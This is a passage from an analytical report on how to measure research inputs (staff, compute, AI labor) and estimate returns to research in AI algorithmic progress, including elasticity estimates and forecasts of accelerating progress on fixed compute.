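| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.9 billion, including other costs | 59% | 52–56% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 75% | 70% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 72% | 69% |

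Most of these shares are probably too low as weights for research, because the staff column covers salespeople and managers as well as researchers. If half of MiniMax's staff costs were for research, compute's share excluding final runs would be 82%. Anthropic's share is also less reliable because the $2.9 billion includes costs such as rent. OpenAI's share looks high partly because its staff figure covers only salaries, while the other companies' figures include stock.

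OpenAI's accounts for 2025 suggest a much lower share for compute. Epoch AI used a projection to estimate the company's R&D compute that year at about $9 billion, or 47% of the $19.18 billion in R&D costs in the audited documents. The other $10 billion must include stock awards and may include purchased data. The projection may also have been too low. Compute is unlikely to have fallen from 87% of research costs to 47% in a year, so most of the change probably comes from what each source counts.

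An older estimate falls in the same range. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, including experiments, and that hardware and energy accounted for the other 51–71%. These figures include each model's final training run but exclude research that didn't lead to a released model.

With compute growing at 1.3 and staff at 0.85, the index grows at 1.08 if compute's share is one half and at 1.26 if it is nine tenths. Nearly all the accounts fall within that range, so the lack of good data on shares has mattered little so far. The shares matter more when one input grows much faster than the others.

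### Adding AI work

AI work enters the sum as a third input with its own share and growth rate. No laboratory has published the share, so suppose it is 5%. OpenAI reported that the fraction of its research compute used for internal coding inference rose 100-fold in six months. That is 4.6 natural log units, or 9.2 per year, and 5% of 9.2 is 0.46. If staff and experiment compute have the other 95% and together grow at 1.15 per year, total input grows at 1.55 per year.

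The 0.46 is almost certainly too high, because an input can't keep a 5% share of spending while it grows 100-fold in six months and the others barely change. Suppose a laboratory spends a steady $95 million on staff and experiments, while its spending on AI work rises from $50,000 to $5 million at constant prices. The share spent on AI work then rises from about 0.05% to 5%, and the contribution of AI work depends on which share is used as the weight.

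| Weight on AI work | Contribution to yearly input growth |
|---|---|
| Share at the start (0.05%) | 0.005 |
| Share at the end (5%) | 0.46 |
| Average of start and end (2.5%) | 0.23 |
| Average share within each month | 0.11 |

Total spending rose from $95.05 million to $100 million with no change in prices, so research input grew by about 5% in six months, or 0.10 at a yearly rate. Updating the share every month gives nearly the same figure. The fixed 5% weight overstates the contribution more than fourfold because it applies the final share to months when AI work was a tiny part of the budget.

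Improvements in the models would add little to this. If each dollar of AI work bought twice as much research by the end of the six months, the contribution would rise by less than 0.02, again because the share was small for most of the period.

A fixed weight can also be too low. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. If AI work started at 5% of research costs and kept doubling monthly while the rest grew at a continuous rate of 1.15 a year, its share would reach 24% after three months and 65% after six. Growth that fast may not last, but a few months of it would make last year's shares outdated. Laboratories that publish spending shares should therefore update them at least quarterly, and monthly while AI work is growing this fast.

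### How easily one input replaces another

Updated shares give the right growth rate whether or not labor and compute can easily replace each other, as long as laboratories minimize costs. If one input becomes less useful at the margin, laboratories spend relatively less on it and its weight falls. An analyst needs an explicit formula when the shares are missing, or when the question concerns a mix of inputs that no laboratory has tried. The most common formula has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

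F(K, L) = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is research compute, L is labor, F is the research input they produce together, and γ sets the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, K^γ · L^(1−γ). Spending shares then stay constant, so fixed weights are exactly right. The faster-growing input loses weight when σ is below 1, because the slower-growing input limits how much it can add, and gains weight when σ is above 1.

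At recent growth rates, σ makes little difference. If compute grows by 1.3 and labor by 0.85 from a starting compute share of 0.67, research input grows by 1.13 at σ = 0.5, by 1.15 at σ = 1 and by 1.16 at σ = 2.58. The difference becomes large when one input grows and the other doesn't, for example if AI multiplies a laboratory's labor by ten while its compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity (σ) | Growth in research input | Weight on labor afterwards |
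|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 5% |
| 1 | 2.1-fold | 33% |
| 2.58 | 3.2-fold | 67% |

At σ = 0.5, unlimited labor would raise research input by at most a factor of 1.5. An index with a fixed 33% weight on labor would have no such limit.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reviews estimates of σ from other parts of the economy. Converted to this notation, they range from about 0.45 to 0.87, with one estimate of 0.7 for US manufacturing. Forethought doubts that they apply to AI research, for three reasons. Most come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold. They reflect hiring more workers rather than smarter or faster ones. Studies over longer periods also find higher values, because companies reorganize around whichever input is plentiful. Forethought's own guess is that σ is between about 0.83 and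 1, based on judgments about how much a laboratory could do with abundant labor, such as designing better experiments and stopping bad ones early, rather than on laboratory data.

### Estimating substitution from laboratories' choices

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research directly, from how four companies responded to changing prices. In their model, each company chooses research compute K and human labor H to minimize the cost of a given F. If r is the price of compute and w is the wage, the cheapest mix satisfies

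ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + σ · ln(γ/(1−γ))

The slope of compute per employee against the relative price of labor is therefore σ. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to labor. At σ = 1, a company doubles its compute per employee, and the split of spending between labor and compute stays the same. At σ = 2.58, it buys six times as much compute per employee, so compute takes a larger share of spending even though it has become cheaper. At σ = 0, it doesn't change its compute per employee.

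The regression uses 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, though the date ranges in the paper add up to 25. Headcounts come from PitchBook, and wages come from the series built from accounts and salary data. Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute by dividing the rental rates of each company's cloud provider by the number of operations the chips could perform. They had to guess which chips each company was using. They also assumed that research compute was one third of the training compute of each year's released models, and they repeated the previous year's figure if a company had no major release. The regression gives each company its own constant, which removes lasting differences in productivity between companies.

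The estimated elasticity of substitution was σ = 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes. The standard error was 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the data.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. Each experiment now costs r times the size of that run, K_tra, so the regression gains a term:

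ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/r) + (1−σ) · ln K_tra

This time the estimate of σ was −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, labor and experiments are perfect complements, so more researchers without more experiments would add nothing.

The two results differ because compute became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. In both versions, labor's share of spending fell, so companies spent a growing share on the other input. If that input is compute, it must have been replacing labor, because its share grew even as it became much cheaper relative to wages. But frontier training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, which raised the price of near-frontier experiments. If companies spent a growing share on experiments despite the rising price,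 they must have had trouble replacing them with labor.

| Version | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards (16 company-years) | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 (23 company-years) | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only (11 years) | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to predict companies' wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

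For raw compute, the finding that compute and labor are substitutes depends on how the analyst prices compute and which years the data cover. With compute prices calculated differently, σ is 0.89, which is on the complements side of 1 but can't be distinguished from 1, given standard errors of 0.10 and 0.12. The estimate for 2020 onwards can't be distinguished from 1 either. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every version, which isn't quite right for raw compute.

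The raw-compute estimate may also be too high because investors were giving AI companies vastly more money to build bigger models while chips were getting cheaper. The regression attributes the whole rise in compute per employee to prices, including any compute that companies would have bought even if prices had not fallen. Using local wages helps only with the labor side. The standard errors are not much help either, because they are clustered by company and there are only four companies.

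Whitfill and Wu give one reason to prefer the version with near-frontier experiments. If raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed σ, but σ changed enormously. However, that version is hard to interpret because the one-third assumption puts the same series on both sides of the equation. Once the regression holds training compute fixed, only headcount varies on the left side, so the estimate shows how headcount moved with prices, not whether companies ran more or fewer experiments. The overlap also helps explain why the equation accounts for 98% of the variation.

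Forethought also objects to treating near-frontier experiments as essential. Over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments. If progress depended on them, it should have slowed. This is a good argument against a σ of zero, but laboratories were doubling their staff every year or so, which could have hidden a milder bottleneck.

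OpenAI found that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026 as researchers used agents more. Its available compute had also grown significantly, so the record could reflect more labor, more compute or both.

Laboratories could much more directly measure how labor and compute combine. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labor and experiment compute, or, to save money, varying only the amount of AI labor. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If the answers were 1.25, 1.5 and 1.9, the two separate gains would multiply to almost the combined gain, which points to an elasticity of substitution (σ) near 1 and a weight on compute of about 65%. If the answers were 1.2, 1.2 and 1.9, the inputs would be complements, since doubling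 either one alone achieves little. Managers' guesses could be wrong, but they would at least concern research compute, which no outsider has measured well.

### When prices don't match value

Even up-to-date shares give the wrong weights if a laboratory can't buy as much of an input as it wants. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, even though infrastructure spending was heading for almost $700 billion that year. Suppose a laboratory pays $2 per GPU-hour under an old contract and would pay $4 for more but can't get any. An extra hour is worth $4 to it, so the weights should value all its compute at $4 per GPU-hour. Compute's share then rises from 67% to 80%, and the index for OpenAI rises from 1.15 to 1.21.

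Market prices sometimes show what an extra hour of compute is worth. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes one example, in which Anthropic bought expensive short-term compute. Weights should use the price of these last purchases, even if most of the company's chips cost less. Similarly, if a laboratory can't hire or train researchers as fast as it would like, each researcher is worth more than their pay, and labor should have a higher weight.

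Scarcity can affect the weights on labor and compute without affecting how much research gets done. After OpenAI restricted its Astra models to more secure environments in August 2026, their allocated compute for one type of training fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed compute went to other models. OpenAI's researchers evidently already had other uses for those chips, but this doesn't show how much an extra chip was worth compared with an extra researcher.

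Counting spending on future research causes a different error. Rijo reports that Anthropic had $895.4 billion of compute commitments, many times its yearly costs. Those commitments pay for chips that the company will use over many years, for customers as well as research, so only the part it uses for research this year belongs in this year's shares. Prepayments for later years should also be subtracted from a yearly budget. If a laboratory spends $300 million on staff and $700 million on compute, but $200 million of the compute is for next year, compute's share of this year's research is 63%, not 70%.

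Hiring can be an investment too. A laboratory that doubles its staff pays many people who are still learning its systems and will do most of their useful work later. If a quarter of staff spending goes to such training, the right weight for compute is 73% rather than its 67% share of spending. An analyst could charge the training spending to the following year, as accountants spread the cost of a machine over its useful life.

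## Cumulative research stocks and their starting values

The methods a laboratory uses this year depend on research from all earlier years as well as this year's. If growth has been steady, an analyst can estimate returns by dividing growth rates, without adding up past research. Otherwise, the analyst has to add it up into a cumulative stock, and the estimated returns can depend heavily on how much research the analyst assumes took place before the data begin.

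### Why efficiency depends on all past research

The law of motion sets the growth rate of efficiency equal to θ · A^(−β) · R^λ. Multiplying both sides by A^β gives

A^(β−1) · dA/dt = θ · R^λ

The left side is the rate of change of A^β, divided by β. Integrating from a starting date 0 to a later date t, which means adding up all the small changes in between, gives

A(t)^β = A(0)^β + βθ · ∫ R^λ dt

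Research in any year adds to A^β, and the addition is permanent. Tadepalli interprets A^β as growing with cumulative research net of duplication.

The starting term A(0)^β can be written as an amount of research too. Let Q(0) = A(0)^β/(βθ). This is the research that would have raised efficiency from zero to its starting level if the same law had always held. Adding the later research gives the full stock, Q(t) = Q(0) + ∫ R^λ dt, and the equation becomes

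A(t)^β = βθ · Q(t)

Doubling Q therefore multiplies efficiency by 2^(1/β). If λ is 1, r equals 1/β, which is the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of the running total of R. If λ is below 1, Q grows more slowly than that total, and r is smaller than 1/β. On a steady path these two differences cancel, so r is still the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of the total.

Forethought defines r in this way and counts all earlier work in the field. At r = 0.7, the stock has to grow 2.7-fold for efficiency to double, so the next doubling takes 1.7 times as much research as the field has done so far. At r = 3, the stock has to grow by only 26%. One argument for using a cumulative total is that researchers find the easier ideas first and each idea improves efficiency by some percentage. Forethought also points to experience curves, in which the cost of a product such as solar panels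 falls by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Forethought acknowledges that this evidence is indirect, because experience curves often reflect practice in manufacturing more than research.

### One series, three answers

Suppose yearly research input is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units, λ is 1, and efficiency doubles four times between the end of year one and the end of year five. Input over the five years totals 31 units, but the data don't show how much research came before year one.

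| Research before year one | Stock at end of year one | Stock at end of year five | Doublings of the stock | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 31 | 4.95 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 2 | 32 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 11 | 41 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

The middle row assumes that input had always doubled every year, so the earlier years contributed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which adds up to 1. That starting stock gives the same r as dividing the growth rates. A larger starting stock raises r because the same new research increases the stock by a smaller proportion but still produces four doublings.

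If λ is below 1, the timing of the earlier research matters as well as its total amount. Suppose λ is 0.5 and researchers did 10 units of work before year one. If they did it all in a single year, it adds √10, or about 3.2, to Q, and r is 1.1. If they did one unit a year for ten years, it adds 10 to Q, and r is 2.1. Spreading the work out adds more to Q because fewer people were duplicating one another's efforts.

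### Setting the starting value from past growth

The most common approach is to assume that input grew at a steady rate before the data begin. If input multiplies by a factor G each year and λ is 1, all the earlier years add up to

research before year one = research in year one / (G − 1)

Ho and Whitfill's figure for the log growth rate of OpenAI's staff is 0.85 a year. At that rate, G is 2.34 and the earlier stock is 0.75 times the first year's input. At 0.32 a year, OpenAI's rate from the end of 2016 to early 2023, the earlier stock is 2.7 times the first year's input.

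The growth rate assumed for the years before the data begin should come from evidence about those years. If an analyst instead extends the growth rate in the data backward, and that growth was smooth, the stock grows exactly as fast as the yearly input. The calculation then gives the ratio of growth rates, which the analyst could have computed without building a stock.

*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, has software efficiency equal to 1 at the start of 2025 and a productivity constant that matches current growth rates. Setting efficiency to 1 only chooses its units. The match to current growth is what fixes the starting stock, because the law of motion implies

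Q(0) = R(0)^λ / (β · g_A)

If efficiency is tripling each year and β is 1, the starting stock equals 0.9 years of research at the current pace. If β is 0.5, it equals 1.8 years. This method is a practical way to start a projection, but it doesn't provide an estimate of r because β has to come from another source.

### Starting at a natural beginning

Another option is to start the stock at zero in the year a field began, such as 2012 for deep learning or 2017 for the Transformer. The first efficiency measurement must then come later, since a stock of zero implies an efficiency of zero.

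Few fields begin from nothing, so starting a research stock at zero when a field begins leaves out earlier work. The Transformer, for example, used ideas from computer vision. Starting at zero when a company is founded is even worse. DeepSeek's headcount began near zero in 2023, but its staff could use everything other laboratories had published.

Erdil and colleagues point out that few fields have followed one law with the same parameters indefinitely far into the past. They suggest choosing a reference date early enough that A^β was tiny compared with its later values, so that the starting term hardly matters. How early that date must be depends on β, which the analyst doesn't know yet. After a 700-fold gain in efficiency, like the one since GPT-2, the starting term makes up 0.14% of A^β if β is 1, which is small enough to ignore, but 27% if β is 0.2.

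### Estimating the starting value

An analyst with enough dated measurements of efficiency can estimate the starting stock along with the other parameters. In the worked example, each assumed starting stock implies a different path for efficiency between the end of year one and the end of year five.

| Research before year one | r | Efficiency doublings in years two, three, four and five |
|---|---|---|
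| 0 | 0.81 | 1.3, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 1.5 |

If λ is known, a single extra measurement is enough to choose between them. Suppose efficiency had risen fourfold by the end of year three and 16-fold by the end of year five. Researchers did 6 units of work in the first of these periods and 30 units in the two together, so

(16^β − 1) / (4^β − 1) = 30/6 = 5

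The solution is β = 1, which gives r = 1.0 and an earlier stock of 1.

This method is sensitive to errors in the middle measurement. If the analyst had measured a 3.2-fold rise by year three instead of a fourfold one, r would be 1.3 and the earlier stock would be 3.3. A fivefold rise would give r = 0.77 and an earlier stock slightly below zero, which is impossible. Estimates of AI efficiency often disagree by far more than 25%, so a few data points can't reliably determine the starting stock for language models.

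For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues didn't have to assume a stock of earlier research, because their model starts from the measured level of efficiency and treats each period's tests as an addition to A^β, with random variation. They estimated r at 0.83, compared with 2.4 from dividing growth rates. With the fitted values of λ and β, the stock was growing more than twice as fast as it would have on a steady path, so each doubling of efficiency took more research than the ratio of growth rates suggests. Some of the gap may also come from a jump in efficiency in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network, because the fitted model allows for occasional jumps while the ratio counts them as ordinary growth.

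Erdil and colleagues had far too little data on their four other fields to determine the starting stock. For these fields, they set both efficiency and input to 1 at the start and used Bayesian estimation, which combines data with a prior, a range of values judged plausible beforehand. They chose a prior under which both series typically grew steadily. In effect, they assumed that the starting stock was probably near the level that steady growth would have produced, but allowed it to be much larger or smaller. They warn that this choice has a significant effect. If progress is slower than the prior suggests, the method tends to attribute some of the shortfall to diminishing returns and lower its estimate of r.

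### When the choice matters

Extending the worked example shows how much a longer record helps. Input and efficiency both keep doubling every year.

| Data | r with no earlier stock | r with an earlier stock of 1 | r with an earlier stock of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.81 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 10 years | 0.90 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 20 years | 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.15 |
| 10 years of input, efficiency from the end of year six | 0.99 | 1.0 | 1.05 |

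Collecting more years of both series helps only slowly, because an error in the starting stock still affects the first measurement. Several years of input data from before the first efficiency measurement help much more. By the end of year six in this example, researchers have done 63 units of work since the data began, so an uncertainty of 10 units about earlier work matters little. Staff counts and publication records often go back further than good efficiency data, and analysts should use those earlier years even though there are no efficiency measurements to compare them with.

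Fast growth also makes the starting stock matter less, because recent work quickly outweighs everything before it. In a slow-growing field, the starting stock can matter even over decades. The number of authors working on SAT solving grew at about 0.08 a year from 1997 to 2018. If it had grown at the same rate before then, the stock at the start of 1997 would have been 12 times that year's input. Setting that stock to zero would cut the estimate of r by almost 60%.

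The results for the fields with little data fit this pattern. In computer vision, where the number of authors grew about 580-fold, the Bayesian estimate of r was almost the same as the ratio of growth rates (1.44 and 1.45). In linear programming, where the number grew only about fourfold, the two differed more (1.08 and 1.51). But the prior also pulls estimates toward 1, so the starting stock may not explain the whole difference.

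Frontier laboratories have grown fast, have short records, and have recently seen a jump in hiring. Suppose a laboratory's research input had long grown at 0.32 a year and then grew at 0.85 for two years. These are OpenAI's staff growth rates before and after early 2023, used here as a stand-in for growth in research input. When the jump began, the stock equaled 3.1 years of research at the pace of the time. The next two years added another 5.3 years' worth at that same pace, so the stock grew 2.7-fold, or by 0.49 a year. If efficiency tripled in each of those two years, dividing its growth rate by the stock's gives r = 2.2, while dividing by staff growth gives 1.3.

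Neither figure is a good estimate for OpenAI. The company also drew on outside research, which would make the starting stock larger and raise r further. But efficiency gains in those two years may have come partly from a growing supply of experiment compute, which this calculation leaves out. Still, the example shows how far the ratio of growth rates can understate r after a hiring boom.

Forethought's estimates use both approaches. For software, it compares the doubling time of research effort with the doubling time of efficiency. This method needs no starting stock but relies on steady growth. For hardware, it cites an estimate that the cost of computing on graphics chips halved about five times for each doubling of cumulative semiconductor research spending between 2006 and 2022. Forethought warns that this estimate may be too high, because factories also became more efficient through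 practice and larger production runs.

### Whether old research loses value

The integral form gives a unit of research from 2015 the same weight as one from 2025. An analyst who thinks old research loses value can subtract a fraction δ of the stock each year:

this year's stock = (1 − δ) · last year's stock + this year's research

Depreciation has no effect on r on a steady path. If 20% of the stock disappears each year in the worked example, past growth implies an earlier stock of 0.83 instead of 1, but the stock still doubles every year and r is still 1.0. Away from a steady path, depreciation can change r. With an earlier stock of 10, r rises from 2.1 to 2.3, because some of the new research only replaces what the laboratory has lost. With no earlier stock, r rises from 0.81 to 0.85.

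Depreciation also implies that efficiency would fall if research stopped. With δ at 20% and β at 1, a laboratory that did no research for a year would need 25% more computation to reach the same performance. That makes little sense for a fixed task, because the old code still works. Developers still use byte-pair encoding and the Transformer, although they may have dropped many other methods from the same years.

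It is more plausible that research loses value when A measures efficiency at the frontier and the frontier keeps moving because, as Chan and colleagues caution, small experiments may reveal little about what works at increasingly large scales. Researchers' judgment may lose value too, if they learned which experiments are worth running by working with models very different from today's.

But growth in model size can also make old research more valuable. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining efficiency has improved by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at frontier scale. Over four years, that would be a 5-fold gain for small models and a 39-fold gain for the largest. The Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with scale, so it has become more useful as models have grown since 2017. Applying a positive δ to the whole stock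 would treat such research as losing value when it has gained value.

Two other effects can look like depreciation, but the law of motion already accounts for them. If the same share of small-scale findings always fails in larger models, the constant θ allows for the wasted work. β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Tadepalli gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, a gain that researchers could make only once. Later researchers have to find other improvements, but models still benefit from the cleaner text. Depreciating the stock because the easy gains are gone would count the same difficulty twice.

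Zero is therefore a reasonable default for δ, with a positive rate as a check. If findings stop working because models get bigger, the loss should depend on growth in training compute rather than on time. Suppose each tenfold increase in the size of the largest training run removes 10% of the stock. If those runs grow 4.5-fold a year, the stock loses about 7% a year, and it would lose nothing in a year when they stayed the same size. A laboratory could measure the real loss by testing how much computation each method it adopted several years ago still saves in its current models.

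## How the choice of input changes the estimated returns

Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a log growth rate of 1.10, and progress has been steady enough to estimate r by dividing efficiency growth by input growth. The estimate then depends only on the choice of input series. The table holds efficiency growth at 1.10 and varies the input.

| Research input | Growth per year | r | Where the growth rate comes from |
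|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 0.85 | 1.3 | OpenAI's staff counts |
| Research staff | 0.60 | 1.8 | Illustrative: the research share of staff falls from 50% to 30% in two years |
| Laboratory staff and outside researchers | 0.48 | 2.3 | Illustrative: each group supplies half the useful ideas, and outside researchers grow at 0.10 |
| Staff and compute | 1.15 | 0.96 | OpenAI's staff counts and compute spending, with a weight of 0.67 on compute |
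| Staff, compute and AI work | 1.25 | 0.88 | Illustrative: AI work grows 100-fold in six months, to 5% of research spending |
| Compute alone | 1.3 | 0.85 | OpenAI's compute spending |
| Staff and near-frontier experiments | 0.28 | 3.9 | Illustrative: the number of these experiments stays constant |

The highest estimate is more than four times the lowest, although efficiency grows at the same rate in every row. Even the estimates in the three rows without invented numbers range from 0.85 to 1.3 and fall on both sides of the threshold of 1.

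The last row follows Whitfill and Wu in assuming that research compute stays a constant fraction of training compute. Staff are then the only part of the input that grows, and their weight is only 0.33, which is why r is so high. If research compute grew at 1.3 a year while the largest training runs grew 4.5-fold, the number of near-frontier experiments would fall by about 18% a year. Research input would then grow at only 0.14, and r would be 7.6. Estimates of r become very unstable when input growth is close to zero.

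### Published estimates and their inputs

Published estimates of r differ in their efficiency data and statistical methods as well as their inputs. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) also defines r differently, with a correction for fixed experiment compute.

| Source | Input | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
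| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues, Stockfish | Test runs | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Tadepalli | Laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Staff and compute | About 1 | None given |
| Davidson and Houlden | Authors in computer vision, with five later adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Forethought | Research effort in several fields | – | 1–4 |

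The ranges aren't directly comparable. Ho and Whitfill give 90% credible intervals, while Tadepalli's range contains 95% of the values from a simulation. Davidson and Houlden got their range by dividing and multiplying their median by three. For Stockfish, the standard error implies a 95% interval of about 0.53 to 1.12, so even the best data don't rule out a value above 1. Chan and colleagues give an interval of 0.38 to 2.71 for Ho and Whitfill's reinforcement learning estimate.

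Part of the spread in estimated returns comes from the choice of input. At an efficiency growth rate of 1.10, an r of 1.89 corresponds to input growth of about 0.58 a year, much slower than the growth of OpenAI's staff. The high value for language models may partly reflect secrecy at the leading companies.

For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues estimated returns of 1.44 using author counts, while Ho and Whitfill later estimated 1.26 using paper counts. The later study may also have used a newer copy of the publication database or different prior assumptions, so the switch to papers may not explain the whole gap. Chan and colleagues describe Ho and Whitfill's input as the number of unique authors, so a reader relying on that description would not see that the two studies used different inputs.

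Differences in efficiency growth explain some of the remaining variation in the estimates. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 by staff growth of 0.86, which gives 1.07. Using 1.10 for efficiency growth instead would give 1.28, almost the same as the 1.3 for total staff in the first table. Cunningham and colleagues get 1 because they assume that efficiency, staff and experiment compute all triple each year.

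The type of efficiency also varies. Epoch AI notes that the computer-vision data measure how much computation training takes, while the reinforcement-learning data measure how much practice a system needs. Neither is quite the same as the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run. The threshold of 1 was derived for that number, so it doesn't apply exactly to either field.

All the central estimates for software are well above those for the economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues' data imply an r of about 0.32 for the United States, and Epoch AI got 0.25 when it repeated the calculation. The estimates for software overlap too much to show which input is best, but they suggest that research on software has had unusually high returns.

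### Returns to labor and returns to all research input

Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth gives a different parameter from dividing it by the growth of a combined index. With a weight of 0.67 on compute and 0.33 on labor, steady progress means

g_A = r · (0.67 · g_K + 0.33 · g_L)

where g_K is the growth of research compute and g_L the growth of labor. At the rates in the first table, r is 0.96. Of the 1.10 in yearly efficiency growth, compute then accounts for 0.83 and labor for 0.27. An analyst who divides the full 1.10 by staff growth gives labor the credit for compute's 0.83 as well.

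The relation between the two ratios is

g_A / g_L = r · (0.33 + 0.67 · g_K / g_L)

The two ratios are equal only if compute and labor grow at the same rate, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. If compute grows faster, the labor-only ratio is higher. At OpenAI's growth rates, it is 1.3 instead of 0.96, about 35% higher.

The labor-only ratio still gives a reasonable forecast if both staff and compute keep growing as they have. It doesn't show what would happen if a laboratory added researchers without adding chips.

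The difference can reverse a conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much a better AI model must raise research effort for progress to become self-sustaining. They measure ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Their condition is

r · (proportional gain in research effort per point) · 6.5 > 1

They estimate that the index rises by 6.5 points when the logarithm of efficiency rises by one. If r is 1, each point must then add about 15% to research effort. They estimate that each point actually adds at most 9%, which they get by spreading a fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff over 16 points of progress. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

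If r were 1.8, as in the row for research staff, the required gain would fall to just under 9%, and progress would barely meet the condition. But that estimate leaves out the growth in compute that helped produce past gains, so using it would make a self-sustaining acceleration look closer than the evidence supports.

### Forecasts with a fixed stock of chips

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research labor grows in proportion to efficiency but experiment compute stays constant. With a weight of one third on labor, each doubling of efficiency raises research input by a factor of 2^(1/3), or only 26%. Progress therefore accelerates only if

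labor share · r > 1

Ho and Whitfill make this correction by dividing their estimates by three. This lowers the value for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, the value for computer vision from 1.26 to 0.42, and the value implied by OpenAI's staff and compute from 0.96 to 0.32. All three corrected values are below 1, although the interval for language models still extends up to 1.07.

This treats the number of papers as a measure of labor and compute together. If the number of papers mainly reflects the number of researchers, the estimate of 1.89 already includes some of compute's contribution, and the corrected value should be lower still.

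The correction has a large effect on forecasts. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values and no compute bottlenecks, which they omit for simplicity, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast. If labor gets only a third of the weight, the effective λ falls to 0.47, and each doubling takes 46% longer than the one before. Nine doublings from the same starting point would then take more than 23 years. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that past growth in compute probably makes existing estimates of r too high for a forecast with fixed compute.

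The labor share affects the corrected value much more than it affects the input index. Raising compute's share from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the combined r only from 1.02 to 0.88, but it lowers the corrected value from 0.51 to 0.09 because the labor share falls from one half to one tenth. Forecasts therefore have to account for uncertainty about spending shares, even when estimates of past returns can safely ignore it.

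Multiplying by a constant labor share is correct only if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1. Whitfill and Wu derive the long-run condition for acceleration in each case. In this report's notation, where γ is the weight on compute, their conditions are as follows.

| Elasticity between labor and compute | Condition for acceleration | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | β < 0 | Ideas must get easier to find |
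| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ) · r > 1 | The labor share reduces the returns |
| Above 1 | r > 1 | Labor can fully make up for the lack of compute |

The last two conditions assume that β is positive. Whitfill and Wu find the first condition fairly implausible, because if ideas got easier to find, a team of human researchers that never grew could produce an explosion without help from AI. The conditions describe the long run, so even with σ below 1, a sudden increase in AI labor could speed up research for a while before compute became the main constraint.

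### Which experiments count

The correction gives a very different answer if researchers need near-frontier experiments and the number of such experiments has stayed constant. Multiplying 3.9 by 0.33 gives 1.3, the same as the labor-only ratio. Only labor grew in the past in this case, so the labor-only ratio already applies to a fixed supply of experiments.

The corrected value is therefore 0.32 if experiments can stay small and all research compute counts, but 1.3 if useful experiments must be close to full size and their number hasn't changed. A value of 0.32 implies that progress would slow down on a fixed stock of chips, and 1.3 implies that it would accelerate. With the other numbers unchanged, the corrected value is 1, the boundary between slowing and accelerating, if the number of useful experiments grew by about 0.12 a year, or 13%, in the past. If it grew faster, the value is below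 1.

Stricter requirements for experiments make acceleration look more likely because they imply that past inputs grew more slowly, which makes the same progress look easier to achieve. However, the calculation assumes that σ is 1, while Whitfill and Wu's own estimate with near-frontier experiments was close to zero. If σ were zero and the number of experiments had stayed constant, research input wouldn't have grown at all, and no finite r could explain steady progress. More likely, researchers also learned from smaller experiments, the number of useful experiments rose, or labor could partly replace experiments.

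An optimist about fixed-compute progress could also argue that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments on models of a given ability, because each model takes less compute to train. A doubling of efficiency would then double both AI labor and the number of experiments, so the labor-share correction would be unnecessary.

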